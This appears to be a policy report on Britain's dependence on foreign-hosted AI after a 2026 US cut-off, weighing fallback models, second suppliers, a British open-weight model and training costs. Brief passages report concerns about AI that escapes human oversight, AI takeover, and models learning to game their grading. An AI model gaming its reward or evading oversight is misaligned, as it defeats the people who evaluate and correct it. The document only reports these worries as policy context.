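The case for having some AI of this kind is much stronger than the case for building new models to provide it.

### How much harm a cut-off would do

Williamson said, correctly, that AI is now built into the four sectors, but some of it might keep working if its suppliers cut off access. For example, a program that looks for fractures in X-rays may run on the hospital's own computer and never contact its maker. Only AI that someone else hosts can be switched off overnight, and the interview included no figures for how much of the AI in these sectors is hosted this way or how much of that is essential.

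The strongest evidence concerns defence and comes from the United States. *The UK’s defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, a guest article published by techUK in April 2026, notes that in February the US military faced losing an AI system it used across its operations, with no adequate substitute, because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The best-funded armed forces in the world had come to depend on one supplier, so Britain's could easily do the same. The article counts more than 400 AI initiatives under way at the Ministry of Defence, though some of these must be trials that could stop for a month with little effect.

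The Pentagon case also suggests that a domestic supplier is not necessarily a safe one, since Anthropic and the Pentagon are both American and still disagreed over what the model could be used for. A British ministry could have the same dispute with a British company, unless its contract gave it a copy of the weights and the right to keep using them.

After June, there was little need to prove that others can withdraw AI. Aleks Turobov, a Cambridge researcher, had described the risk eight months before the order in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?* (2025). He pointed out that US export controls, sanctions rules and cloud companies' terms of use all reserve a right to end access in line with American foreign policy. He wrote that a government that can use AI only on one vendor's terms has "rented access".

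One objection to the warning is that the June cut-off lasted only 19 days and left Anthropic's other models running. If something similar happened once every five years, a hospital would be without its preferred model about 1% of the time, which most hospitals could tolerate. The best reply is that this average is misleading, because political cut-offs do not happen at random. A government is most likely to restrict AI during a security scare or an international dispute, when British intelligence analysts and network defenders would need it most. Washington also decided how long the June outage lasted, and it kept the right to impose the controls again. This reply applies to defending a hospital's network, but much less to writing discharge letters.

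### Cheaper ways to keep the service running

Britain could protect itself against many cut-offs by using several suppliers. Turobov argues that a government that controls its own data infrastructure can switch between providers, bargain over price and insist that their products work together. A second American model would have been enough in June, but a hospital would need a supplier in another country or a downloaded open-weight model if the order were wider.

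The downloaded open-weight model is the more serious challenge to Williamson's proposal, because somebody else has paid to train it and Britain can already use it without asking anyone, subject to its licence. If the aim is to keep hospitals running through a repeat of June's events, the government could choose a good model now, test it on real work and reserve some machines to run it.

There are still a few things to say for a British model:

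- Foreign developers might stop publishing their weights. Britain would keep its old copies, but they would gradually fall behind.
- British officials might distrust a model's origin, or come under American pressure not to use a Chinese one.
- People who have trained a model themselves know more about how to repair and adapt it.

These advantages are real but smaller than they look. A British model would also fall behind unless somebody paid for new versions, and the Treasury could stop funding them as easily as a foreign company could stop releasing its models. Engineers can learn a good deal by adapting someone else's open-weight model, which costs far less than building one. A national model would therefore mainly protect the UK if good open-weight models from acceptable countries became scarce. That could happen, but it is a different danger from the one the June order exposed.

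In Stan's account, Williamson worried about services in defence, national security, infrastructure and healthcare, but he proposed the smaller models for start-ups. For such a model to help a hospital, a start-up would have to adapt it to medical work, test it, sell it to the hospital and install it on machines that nobody abroad controls. This might take a couple of years, and most start-ups would not finish. Perhaps Williamson also expected the armed forces and the health service to use the models directly, in which case helping start-ups would be an extra benefit rather than the purpose.

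### Foreign chips, and the institute's own interest

A British model would still run on foreign chips, which some critics consider fatal to the whole idea of AI sovereignty. This objection does not defeat Williamson's more modest claim that Britain should not depend solely on AI that others could switch off, because chips already installed in Britain would keep working after their maker stopped taking orders. An embargo would leave Britain with a working model that it could not easily improve, which would be uncomfortable but much better than immediately having none.

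The institute would gain from the policy its head recommended, since its staff could build what he was urging the country to seek. Its independence from ministers is also fairly limited in practice. In a Lords debate in September 2025, published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance assured peers that the institute was independent, then said there was a plan for it to deliver AI for the government's missions, including defence, climate and healthcare.

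But the idea predates both Williamson's appointment and Kyle's letter. In 2023 Michael Wooldridge, then one of the institute's programme directors for AI, wrote that there were many arguments for a sovereign capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. He said in *Guest Editorial* that a few foreign-owned companies controlled these models because of the enormous cost in computers and data. So Williamson did not invent the case to please his funder, although the institute also stood to gain from it in 2023.

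Williamson has a stake in the institute's budget, but there is little reason to discount what he said about dependence, because MPs and the Oxford researchers had reached similar conclusions without such a stake. Ministers would be wise to get a second opinion on whether the Turing should build models or test and adapt other people's, because there he is asking for funding.

### Whether allies could guarantee access

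An agreement with Washington could protect access to frontier models, which a smaller British model cannot do. The agreement would cost very little, and it might require, say, 90 days' notice before the US government cut off any British service named in it. That notice would be valuable to a hospital, which could use the time to move to another model and test it properly.

However, the United States would want an exception for emergencies. In June, officials believed, or said they believed, that Fable 5 was dangerous in the wrong hands, and no government is likely to promise to leave a dangerous model running for foreigners for three months. With that exception, the agreement would protect Britain from a trade dispute but not from another order like the one it had just experienced.

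In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, Tinline (2026) argues that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up either its autonomy or the transatlantic alliance. He accepts that American defence technology is the most advanced on offer and that buying it means giving up some sovereignty. Some people worry that building its own AI would damage Britain's alliance with the US, but Tinline's view seems right for a fallback model, because the US government has little reason to object if British hospitals keep a weaker model in reserve while still paying American companies for a better one.

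The two approaches can also support each other. The Cambridge Bennett School's brief on AI sovereignty (2025) recommended partnerships with foreign companies that would build domestic capacity in the long term as well as provide access today. For example, Britain could ask an American developer to train British engineers to run its models on British machines. If the partnership broke down, the engineers would still have the skills to run another developer's models.

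### What Britain could inspect

Williamson also objected to systems "we can't inspect". How much a state can inspect depends partly on whether it has a system's weights, though it doesn't need them to answer the most ordinary questions.

| What officials might want to know | Through a hosted service | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model makes mistakes on a particular job | Send it test cases | The same |
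| Whether it serves some groups of patients worse than others | Send it test cases and compare the groups | The same |
| Whether today's model is the one they tested | Trust the provider | Compare the files |
| What it could do without its safeguards | Ask the provider for a special version | Retrain it to stop refusing, then test it |
| How it arrives at an answer | Mostly guesswork, unless the provider helps | Study its internal activity, with methods that are still incomplete |
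| What text it learned from | Ask the developer | Ask the developer |

Turobov goes further, writing that governments cannot assess a model's bias, accuracy or compliance with regulations unless they have its weights, its training data and its decision logic. That claim is too strong for accuracy, because a hospital can send a hosted model the notes of 1,000 past patients and have doctors check the letters it writes.

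Suppose the hospital checks 1,000 letters and finds no wrong doses. If the true error rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of that result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But if it sends 50,000 letters a year, it still cannot rule out 150 with a wrong dose. To get a tighter limit, it would have to check more letters, even if it had the model's weights. The calculation also assumes that next year's letters will resemble the ones in the test. According to the techUK article, inputs in government work often change, and models fail in ways that the first evaluation did not reveal.

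Officials who hold a model's weights can be sure that nobody has changed it since they tested it. A provider can change a hosted model overnight, and Fable 5 came back in July with different safeguards. Officials with the weights can also run as many tests as they like without the provider watching. This would matter to an intelligence agency, whose questions might reveal what it is working on.

An institution can own a model without understanding it. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so even the engineers who trained the model have to find out what it can do largely by testing it, as outsiders do. If the Turing trained its own model, it would at least know what text had gone in. That would help it check, for instance, whether the model had already seen the answers to a medical exam that officials were using as a test, but it would still have to check any doses the model recommended.

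The techUK article goes furthest on this subject, arguing that sovereignty depends on being able to verify independently what a system does, and that Britain should fund this work as critical national infrastructure. It mentions specialist AI-testing companies, which would presumably benefit from such a policy. It also cites research by CETaS, Williamson's own security centre, as evidence that defence officials still treat testing as a source of delay. Better testing would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. But an untested fallback is little better than none, and testing would tell a hospital in advance whether its fallback was safe to use.

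Turobov makes a stronger case about the hundreds of ordinary systems already used in hospital trusts, welfare offices and councils, where auditors can see only what the vendor allows. He thinks the state needs sovereignty over the infrastructure before it can demand more access. It's hard to see why, since Parliament could require suppliers to public services to open their systems to auditors, or officials could put this in the contract, wherever the servers are and whoever owns them. A large American company might refuse, and then the government would have to be willing to buy from someone else.

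### Lagarde's warning for Europe

Four weeks before Williamson's interview, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), gave a similar warning about the European economy as a whole. In her Vienna speech of 14 September, *A new age of capital* (ECB, 2026), she said that within a few years AI would be screening goods at borders, choosing tax returns to audit, dispatching trains, watching patients on wards and clearing bank payments. *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that a withdrawal of access would affect every sector at once, and that this was "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe".

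Lagarde had in mind a partner that threatens to cut Europe off to win a negotiation, for example over tariffs or digital taxes. The June order was different, because Washington asked nothing of Britain or the EU and cut off Americans too. Her scenario went a step beyond anything that had happened, though not a very large one, since the order had shown that Washington could cut off access.

Her claim that the leverage is new is somewhat doubtful, because Russia supplied much of Europe's gas until 2022 and used it to apply pressure. Depending on foreign gas is in some ways less risky, though. Countries can store gas before the winter, and a reduced flow takes weeks to cause harm, whereas a provider can cut off access to a hosted model in an afternoon. A downloaded model is the closest equivalent to stored gas, although it becomes outdated rather than being used up.

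The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Європа стикається з безпрецедентним ризиком опинитися відрізаною від технологій ШІ* (2026) reports that Lagarde's speech also called for Europe to build more computing capacity and to have models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run on European infrastructure, so that any threat to cut it off would lose its force. Her proposal is close to Williamson's idea, but it adds a point he did not make in the interview, that a fallback can be useful even if nobody ever uses it.

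In an invented example, the US government wants Britain to drop a tax worth £1 billion and cuts off American AI until it does. If this costs Britain £50 million a day, holding out becomes more expensive than giving in after 20 days. If fallback models prevent four-fifths of the loss, Britain can hold out for 100 days, and American companies lose their British sales throughout. Knowing this, the US government might not make the threat. This deterrent depends on the fallback working well enough to be believable and on who bears the remaining loss. If it falls mainly on the intelligence agencies, ministers may give in anyway.

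Lagarde also said in the speech that rapid adoption of AI could raise Europe's productivity by 4% within a decade, which gives a rough idea of how much might eventually be at stake. If a country gained that 4% and then lost all its AI for 19 days, the simplest estimate of the damage would be 4% of 19 days' output, or about 0.2% of a year's. The real figure could be far higher, because a railway that no longer employs human dispatchers cannot bring them back at short notice. It could also be lower, because a cut-off is much less likely to remove every model than to remove two.

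Lagarde had a much more expensive project in mind than Williamson. Reuters' *Europe facing unprecedented risk of being cut off from AI, Lagarde warns* (2026) reports that she wanted Europe to become a producer of AI, both for autonomy and for the efficiency gains needed to maintain its way of life. By her count, the United States produced 59 notable models in the previous year and China 35, while France and Britain produced one each. She estimated the shortfall in European data centres over the next ten years at up to €600 billion.

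The US hosts three-quarters of the world's AI compute and Europe 5%, according to the speech. The Oxford researchers put Britain alone at around 4%. The two estimates must use different data or different definitions of Europe, but either way no European country has a large share.

### Whether middle powers could act together

If neither Britain nor France can keep up alone, they might do better together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that middle powers can keep a meaningful amount of choice by cooperating. About ten days after Williamson's interview, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain to help organise this cooperation, since other middle powers were coming to see the need for it.

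The Oxford group's proposed consortium would build advanced AI jointly, while Turobov's proposed alliance would mainly agree on standards. The alliance might include Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its members would share testing facilities, accept one another's safety assessments, and make it easier to move data between systems. Companies could then sell the same product across the whole group, and the members would bargain with the big technology firms together.

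Shared standards would help in an outage. If a hospital in Leeds lost its American model, it could switch to a Canadian one that a Canadian laboratory had already tested for medical work, provided Britain accepted the results. The hospital would still check the model on its own letters, but it would not have to repeat months of safety tests. The standards would not help if no member had a model that could do the job.

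Bargaining together could help more, because some of these countries make things that American AI companies need. South Korean firms supply much of the memory in advanced AI chips, and Japanese firms supply materials for making the chips. A threat to withhold these supplies would be credible only if the members stayed united, and most rely on the United States for defence. Washington could also offer one member early access to the next version of Mythos. British banks waited months for the last version, and a British government might find the offer hard to refuse.

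Turobov also wants Britain to reserve a growing share of public AI contracts outside defence for British-owned firms based in Britain. This fits badly with his view that control of a technology matters more than where it comes from, since a British-owned firm's software may still depend on an American model.

The alliance would also have little influence over the most advanced systems, which the United States and China build. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to press for global guardrails against people losing control of increasingly powerful AI, but that it needs the support of both countries.

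Williamson seems less worried than many about that danger, at least in its extreme form. He told the Guardian that he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages that some people in the industry give for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, has long considered the risk of an AI takeover substantial, though a takeover need not mean extinction, so the two men were not quite discussing the same event. One of Christiano's worries is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to game the grading. Williamson is right that nobody can calculate the chance of extinction from past cases, because there aren't any. But such thin evidence can't support an estimate of 0.1% any more than one of 20%, and a government has to plan for the possibility anyway. In remarks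 to MPs on 30 November, published as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham said that countries must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI.

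## Government decisions and the Turing's roadmap, October to December 2026

Since at least 12 October, Burnham's government had been more worried about AI that nobody could stop than about others cutting off the UK's access to AI. That day, two days after the Guardian published Williamson's interview, Narayan announced a set of AI measures in a speech at Imperial College London. Most concerned AI systems that escape human control or attackers who use AI.

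### The measures of 12 October

In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers said they would:

- extend two pilots in which officials used frontier models to defend government computer systems, and which had helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses
- consider stronger protection for hospitals, utilities and other essential services through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, including against AI that evades human oversight
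- work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision
- look at how organisations could identify and report near misses

The government's only substantial decision was to extend the pilots. Otherwise, it promised only to examine issues and settle the details later with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators. A month earlier it had rejected Clement-Jones's kill-switch amendment to the same bill, but it was now at least willing to consider what the bill could do about runaway AI.

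The pilots could make Britain more dependent on foreign AI. The leading frontier models are American, and a security team that comes to rely on one to find software flaws will struggle if the US government issues another order like the one in June. The flaws still need to be repaired, but the extended programme would be a sensible place to try out a second supplier.

Reporting near misses could also help with lost access, if ministers defined the term broadly. A hospital whose software stopped on 12 June, and whose doctors coped by typing, had a near miss. The government could learn more from a few dozen such reports about which services rely on which models than it knew in the summer. A narrower definition would exclude them. The government's proposals would require data centres to report incidents that significantly affect their services, or could, but a data centre works normally when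 a developer withdraws one model from it.

Narayan also confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The wording suggests that British testers now needed some help from Washington. *Locked in*, published on 11 November by the left-leaning think tank IPPR, says that the US had asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. That makes it more likely that American pressure was behind Anthropic's decision in September to release Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. Even Britain's work on dangerous AI therefore depends on access that another government can restrict.

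In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) mentioned open models only as a difficulty. He said that increasingly capable models "are distributed openly", so no country can isolate itself from their risks. He is right, but the same openness lets a British hospital keep a model that nobody can take away. If the UK government pressed other countries to restrict open-weight models, perhaps through its G20 presidency in 2027, it would make its own cheapest fallback harder to get.

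### The nearest thing to an answer

Narayan came closest to answering Williamson on 24 October, when the Treasury announced its AI spending ahead of the Budget. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," he said in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Four days later, the government wrote in HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) that Britain "cannot rely entirely on infrastructure located overseas" as AI becomes integral to the NHS and defence.

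Williamson was talking about who can switch a system off, Narayan about where it was built, and the Treasury about where the computers are, although the other two statements sound like his and "entirely" means the same as his "solely". An American shutdown order would stop Fable 5 even if it ran in Slough, where it would meet the Treasury's test. A Chinese open-weight model on an NHS machine would keep running despite such an order, though it fails Narayan's test.

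The Chancellor, John Healey, delivered the Budget on 28 October. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the AI package at more than £700 million.

| Budget item | Amount | What it is mainly for |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Detecting biological threats and developing treatments |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing models and setting technical standards |
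| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending against cyberattacks with AI agents |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million extra | Investing in British AI companies |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Detecting and responding to AI agents outside their intended controls |
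| Cyber security in public services | £24 million | Protecting hospitals, schools and councils |

The security items in the table total £479 million, eight times the new money for the Sovereign AI Fund. The package also included money for chip design in Edinburgh and a centre in Manchester to train people in AI. The Treasury claimed that the part of the package backing British firms would "make sure the UK isn't reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". That claim is far too strong for a 12% increase in a £500 million fund, and none of the sums in the table pays for a general-purpose British model or for fallbacks in hospitals.

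The biosecurity laboratory shows how the two concerns can conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with up to £200 million in model credits, which is more than the public money for the whole initiative. Such credits normally pay for use of a hosted model. If the US government again ordered Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, the laboratory could not use its credits with the company until the order ended. Biology is one of the subjects on which a nervous government is most likely to restrict a model. Britain should probably accept the generous offer, but it should also have another way to run the laboratory's most urgent work.

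### What UKAI asked for

Two days before the Budget, UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, asked Healey for a national sovereign AI strategy with substantial funding. Its chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Action Plan, the Sovereign AI Fund and the hardware plan, but said "nothing joins them together" (Koopman, 2026, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*). He warned that Britain could become a "vassal state", dependent on the countries that control AI infrastructure.

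UKAI's members would gain from such a strategy, just as the signatories of September's £20 billion letter would have gained from theirs. The complaint is still fair, because no programme is responsible for ensuring that a hospital can keep working when its usual model becomes unavailable. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point calls piecemeal funding "tactical at best" in *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans* (Woollacott, 2026), and wants a detailed strategy written into the defence budget. Check Point is Israeli, so she presumably does not want a strategy that excludes foreign suppliers.

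UKAI pointed to a recent Google Cloud outage that it said had affected banks, businesses and courts. Nobody ordered that outage, but the effect on a court is much the same whether a service breaks down or is cut off on foreign orders. A second supplier would help in either case, provided it did not also run on Google's machines. Breakdowns are also much more common than foreign orders, which makes it easier to justify the cost of preparing for both.

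HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) did not supply the strategy, leaving the government's larger vision to a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, neither of which had appeared. It did make a new offer to "strategic" data centres, which will get quicker grid connections and help with planning if they meet five tests, on energy bills, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. The government estimates that Britain will need 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, partly so that it has "secure access to AI models locally". Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) points out that the covenant setting out these tests does not define which sites count as strategic. A day after the Budget, Koopman's *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (2026) reported that projects were already stuck in planning.

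More British data centres would help if the world ran short of compute, the danger the covenant describes, but they would offer less protection against a foreign order. *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation*, a note by the law firm Macfarlanes, warns that data hosted in Britain may still be subject to foreign legal claims, and says this is pushing customers towards cloud services governed only by English law. A contract for such a service would let a hospital sue a supplier that cut it off, but it would not keep the service running.

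### The CETaS roadmap

CETaS, the Turing's security research centre, published a roadmap for AI sovereignty on 18 November, three weeks after the Budget. Its aim is to keep Britain's options open, and it rejects self-sufficiency as a goal. It makes these main proposals:

- An AI minister should be in charge of sovereignty by early 2027.
- Britain should have a medium-sized open-weight model of its own, with a first build in late 2027.
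- A "Strategic AI Capability" label should go to firms that accept certain obligations in return for certain benefits.
- Sectors at risk should have two AI suppliers from different countries, and should rehearse switching between them.
- The most important services should also have a fallback model that is hosted in the UK and already tested.

These recommendations come from a research centre, and ministers are free to ignore them. They are more practical than most of what came out of the autumn's debate, because the last two describe steps a hospital could take.

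The principle behind them has good support from economics. In *AI and sovereignty*, the economist Allas (2026) argues that the useful question is for which uses, and in which parts of the supply chain, sovereignty is worth paying for. She thinks people underestimate how many substitutes exist, citing a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of the trade that is concentrated among a few. That figure covers trade in general, so it may be too high or too low for AI. In one way AI is easier to replace than a mineral, since software can send its next request to another company within a second. But a hospital, for example, can switch this way only if somebody has already opened an account with the other company, adapted the instructions and tested the results.

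Putting one minister in charge would be the cheapest and quickest of the proposals. The Council for Science and Technology had already asked for a single official to coordinate investment. Narayan is the obvious candidate, since Burnham has given him a seat at the cabinet table. But he would need some power over other departments. The health service buys its own software and the Treasury wrote the data centre covenant, so a minister who could only make requests of them would not change much.

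The label could answer Darling's complaint in July that the government had attached no conditions to its investments in AI companies. Its value would depend on what firms had to promise and what they got in return. If a firm only had to be British and promising, the label would be a marketing aid. A hospital would benefit most from a requirement that a firm leave its customers a working copy of the model, with the right to keep using it, if the firm went bankrupt, moved abroad or received a foreign order. Firms would want something substantial in exchange, and most would value public contracts more than another grant. The label would also achieve little unless ministers checked that firms kept their promises. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833.

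CETaS is part of the institute that has been proposing a British model to ministers since at least July, so its recommendation to build one is not independent advice. Organisations could follow the supplier and fallback rules with existing models, whether or not a medium-sized model would be good enough.

### How a hospital would apply the rules

A hospital would first have to find out which of its software uses AI, which model each product relies on, and who runs that model. Often only the software supplier knows. A hospital that buys a program for drafting discharge letters has probably never dealt with the model's developer, so in practice the duty to have a second model would fall on the program's supplier, through its contract with the hospital.

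Next it would have to decide what "from different countries" means, because the developer, the cloud company and the data centre may each be subject to a different government. For example, the hospital's main model might be American, and its supplier might be considering a model from Cohere, the Canadian developer, or a downloaded model as the second.

| Second model | If Washington stops American AI developers serving Britain | If Washington also stops American cloud companies |
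|---|---|---|
| Another American developer's | Lost | Lost |
| Cohere's, on an American company's cloud | Works | Lost |
| Cohere's, on a Canadian or British company's machines | Works | Works |
| A downloaded model on machines the NHS controls | Works | Works |

A hospital that looked only at the developer's nationality would think that it was safe in the second row.

Some invented numbers show why a supplier's country matters. Suppose that each supplier is down 0.5% of the time because of ordinary breakdowns, independently of the other, and that government orders stop all of a country's suppliers 1% of the time. With one American supplier, the hospital has no service for about 131 hours a year. Adding a second American supplier covers the breakdowns but not the orders, so the total falls to about 88 hours. If the second supplier is from another country, both are out at once for about two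 hours a year. This assumes that the two governments act independently. If the second supplier were Canadian and Canada usually copied American restrictions within a day, most of the benefit would disappear, so a hospital should prefer a supplier from a country with its own reasons to keep serving Britain.

Practising with the second supplier makes it usable as a backup. Instructions written for one model often work less well with another, an unused account can lapse, and a supplier that suddenly gains thousands of British customers may ration its service. The hospital could guard against the first two problems by having the second model draft one letter in twenty all year round. If the hospital writes 50,000 letters a year, that is 2,500. If doctors find no wrong doses in those, the hospital can be fairly confident that the second model makes fewer than 1.2 such mistakes per 1,000 letters.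 At, say, 4p a letter, using the second model would cost £100 a year, and the doctors ought to be reading every draft anyway.

The larger costs are the first round of testing, the programmer's time to keep both connections working, and the fee for reserved capacity. Around 200 NHS trusts should not each pay for these separately. The health service could test a short list of pairs once and leave each hospital to check the results on its own letters. Each additional supplier is also one more company that receives patients' notes and could leak them. For discharge letters, a hospital might reasonably decide that a second hosted supplier is enough and that it doesn't need a UK-hosted fallback.

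The team that looks for intruders in the hospital's network cannot stop for three weeks, and the second supplier might face the same restriction if governments were worried about hacking abilities in general, as they were in June. The hospital, or more likely a national NHS security team, would therefore want a downloaded model on its own machines. It would test this by disconnecting the outside models for a day, asking colleagues to attack the network, and counting how many attacks the fallback found. If the fallback found seven in ten and the usual model nine, the team would know how many more people to bring in during a cut-off.

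European rules could make it easier or harder to switch suppliers. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from CITP, a university research centre on trade policy, suggests that Britain align closely with the EU on switching and interoperability while keeping its own rules on sovereignty and public purchasing. That would help a hospital that wants to change suppliers, because a company that has to make its service easy to leave in order to sell in Germany has little reason to build a different one for Britain.

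### How a grid operator would apply them

Electricity engineers already plan this way, keeping enough reserve running to cover the sudden loss of the largest source of supply, whatever the cause. The same approach would suit AI, but an electricity network has less time to respond to a failure than a hospital does, and an AI system that gives wrong answers can do more harm than one that is unavailable.

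Some of an operator's AI needs no second supplier. A program that forecasts demand from weather and past use may run on the operator's own computers, so it would keep working if the supplier cut off access. The rules matter for a hosted model, such as one that reads fault reports during a storm and suggests which repairs to do first. After the June order, an operator should assume that it will lose access to the model during a night shift, without useful warning.

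Switching to the second model automatically could be a mistake. If it ranks the repairs differently, engineers in the middle of a storm would get contradictory advice on a screen that looks the same. It would be safer for the software to alert the engineers that the first model is unavailable, return them to the procedure they used before they had AI, and bring in the second model when the shift manager approves it.

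An AI agent that could operate switches itself would need more care. Suppose it has to disconnect and earth a damaged line before a repair crew touches it, but loses access to its model after the first step. A replacement model without a record of the completed steps might repeat or skip one. The operator would have to keep that record outside both models and have a person check the actual position of every switch before anything continued. The operator could rehearse this on a simulator, then on a small part of the real network with extra engineers present.

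A national operator probably counts as one of the most important services, so it would also need the UK-hosted fallback. Hosting in the UK would not be enough if a foreign company ran the machines through its own control plane. The operator would need the weights, the passwords and enough working chips, and it should test the fallback by running for a whole day with its connections to foreign cloud companies cut. The main difficulty is maintaining the fallback through years when it isn't needed. Staff leave, the fallback model falls behind the one in regular use, and the finance department may question the cost of machines that are rarely used. A regulator would have to ask for the result of the latest test.

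### The position in early December

On 30 November Burnham wrote about AI to the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the Commons select committees. *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026) is two pages long, too short for the joined-up strategy that UKAI wanted. Burnham's remarks to MPs the same day, about humans always keeping control, were closer to Narayan's October speech than to Williamson's interview.

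By then the government had decided to spend more on defending against dangerous AI, to add to the Sovereign AI Fund and to help some data centres connect to the grid. In December it named the first two winners of its £100 million competition for British AI in public services. The two-supplier rule, the rehearsals, the UK-hosted fallback, the label and the British model were still proposals.

On the day of Burnham's letter, the former technology secretary published *Prepare or decline* (Kendall, 2026), which says Britain will succeed with AI only if the government makes it a top priority, and that "This has not been the case so far." Kendall was responsible for AI until the summer, so the criticism applies partly to her, but she also knew better than most how much attention it got. *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption*, a December comment from the Institute for Government,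 a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, also treats the government as not yet ready.

IPPR considers it "a realistic possibility" that critical systems would lose access. It describes a dispute between those who would accept dependence on the United States and negotiate the best terms available, and those who would spread Britain's reliance over more countries and build technology that other countries need. IPPR prefers a version of the second approach in which Britain pools its capability with other middle powers, because it doubts that Britain could control an indispensable part of the supply chain alone. Pooling would take years and require the agreement of several governments. The CETaS rules on suppliers and rehearsals require neither, so a hospital could start on them whichever approach Britain takes.

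Kendall wants Burnham to put AI at the centre of the 10 Year Plan and the next spending review. Those are also the next obvious chances to fund the roadmap, which came out too late for the Budget. For a British model to have its first build in late 2027, somebody would have to commit the money, reserve the chips and hire the engineers, probably by the spring.

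## Whether a smaller British model could serve as a fallback

Europe already has a model like the medium-sized British one in the CETaS roadmap. In September 2025 a group of Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a publicly funded model whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, or weights. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Britain has a similar supercomputer, so a model of this size is a good basis for a cost estimate, though CETaS may have a different size in mind.

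### What training would take

For every token, a computer does about two calculations per parameter to predict the next token, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The whole job therefore takes roughly

6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 calculations.

Isambard-AI, the public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips. If each can do 10^15 calculations a second, and training uses 40% of that speed, the machine does about 2.2 × 10^18 a second. At that rate, it would finish a training run of about 6 × 10^24 calculations in about 33 days.

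*Isambard-AI*, a 2024 paper by the machine's designers, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, lists 5,448 chips and a total speed of over 21 exaFLOPS, or almost 4 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. That speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and it seems to include a shortcut for skipping zeros that training rarely uses. For 16-bit arithmetic, 10^15 per chip is about right.

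The 40% figure is more doubtful. The Swiss used the same kind of chip, and each one processed 723 tokens a second, about 30% of its maximum speed. They also lost time to failures and restarts. They estimated that, with everything already set up, training the model would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips.

| Assumption | Days on the whole of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|
| 40% of the chips' speed, with no interruptions | 33 |
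| The speed the Swiss measured, with no interruptions | 44 |
| The Swiss estimate for a realistic run | 68 |

The last figure, nearly ten weeks, is the best one to use for planning. Even that is right only if the work divides as efficiently among 5,448 chips as among 4,096, and if every other user of the machine can wait.

The Swiss team expected a failure every few hours, so the software saved its progress every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. A fault in Nvidia's driver made performance unpredictable, a bug in the Linux operating system crashed machines, and slow storage delayed training until engineers moved the data to faster disks. Britain could avoid some of this trouble because the Swiss have published their training code and both supercomputers are HPE Cray machines with the same Nvidia chips.

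Isambard-AI will cost over £300 million across its expected five or six years, including electricity and staff. That is about £150,000 a day, or £1.15 for each hour on one chip. Ten weeks on the whole machine would cost about £10 million. The Cambridge brief put the cost of an advanced general-purpose model at over £1 billion, so the machine time for a British Apertus would cost about a hundredth as much.

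But £10 million pays only for one successful run. Before that, engineers have to test designs on smaller models, collect the text, filter it and remove duplicates. The resulting model can continue a piece of writing but follows instructions poorly, so it needs further training on examples and feedback before a doctor could use it. About 100 people put their names to the Swiss report. If a British project needed the equivalent of 50 full-time staff for two years, at £100,000 each a year including overheads, they would cost another £10 million.

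All this might come to £30 million or £40 million, about 2% of the public compute funding the government has promised by 2030. Money is unlikely to stop Britain from making a model of this size. Getting enough computing time may be harder, because Sovereign AI offers a company at most a million chip-hours, and the main Apertus training run took about six million.

### What running it would take

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes if each parameter uses two bytes, or 70 gigabytes if engineers round each parameter to one byte, which usually does little harm. One of Isambard-AI's chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so the rounded version fits on a single chip. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Apertus's design uses about a third of a megabyte per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a discharge letter and notes totalling 4,000 tokens, so one chip could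 work on fewer than 20 such letters at once.

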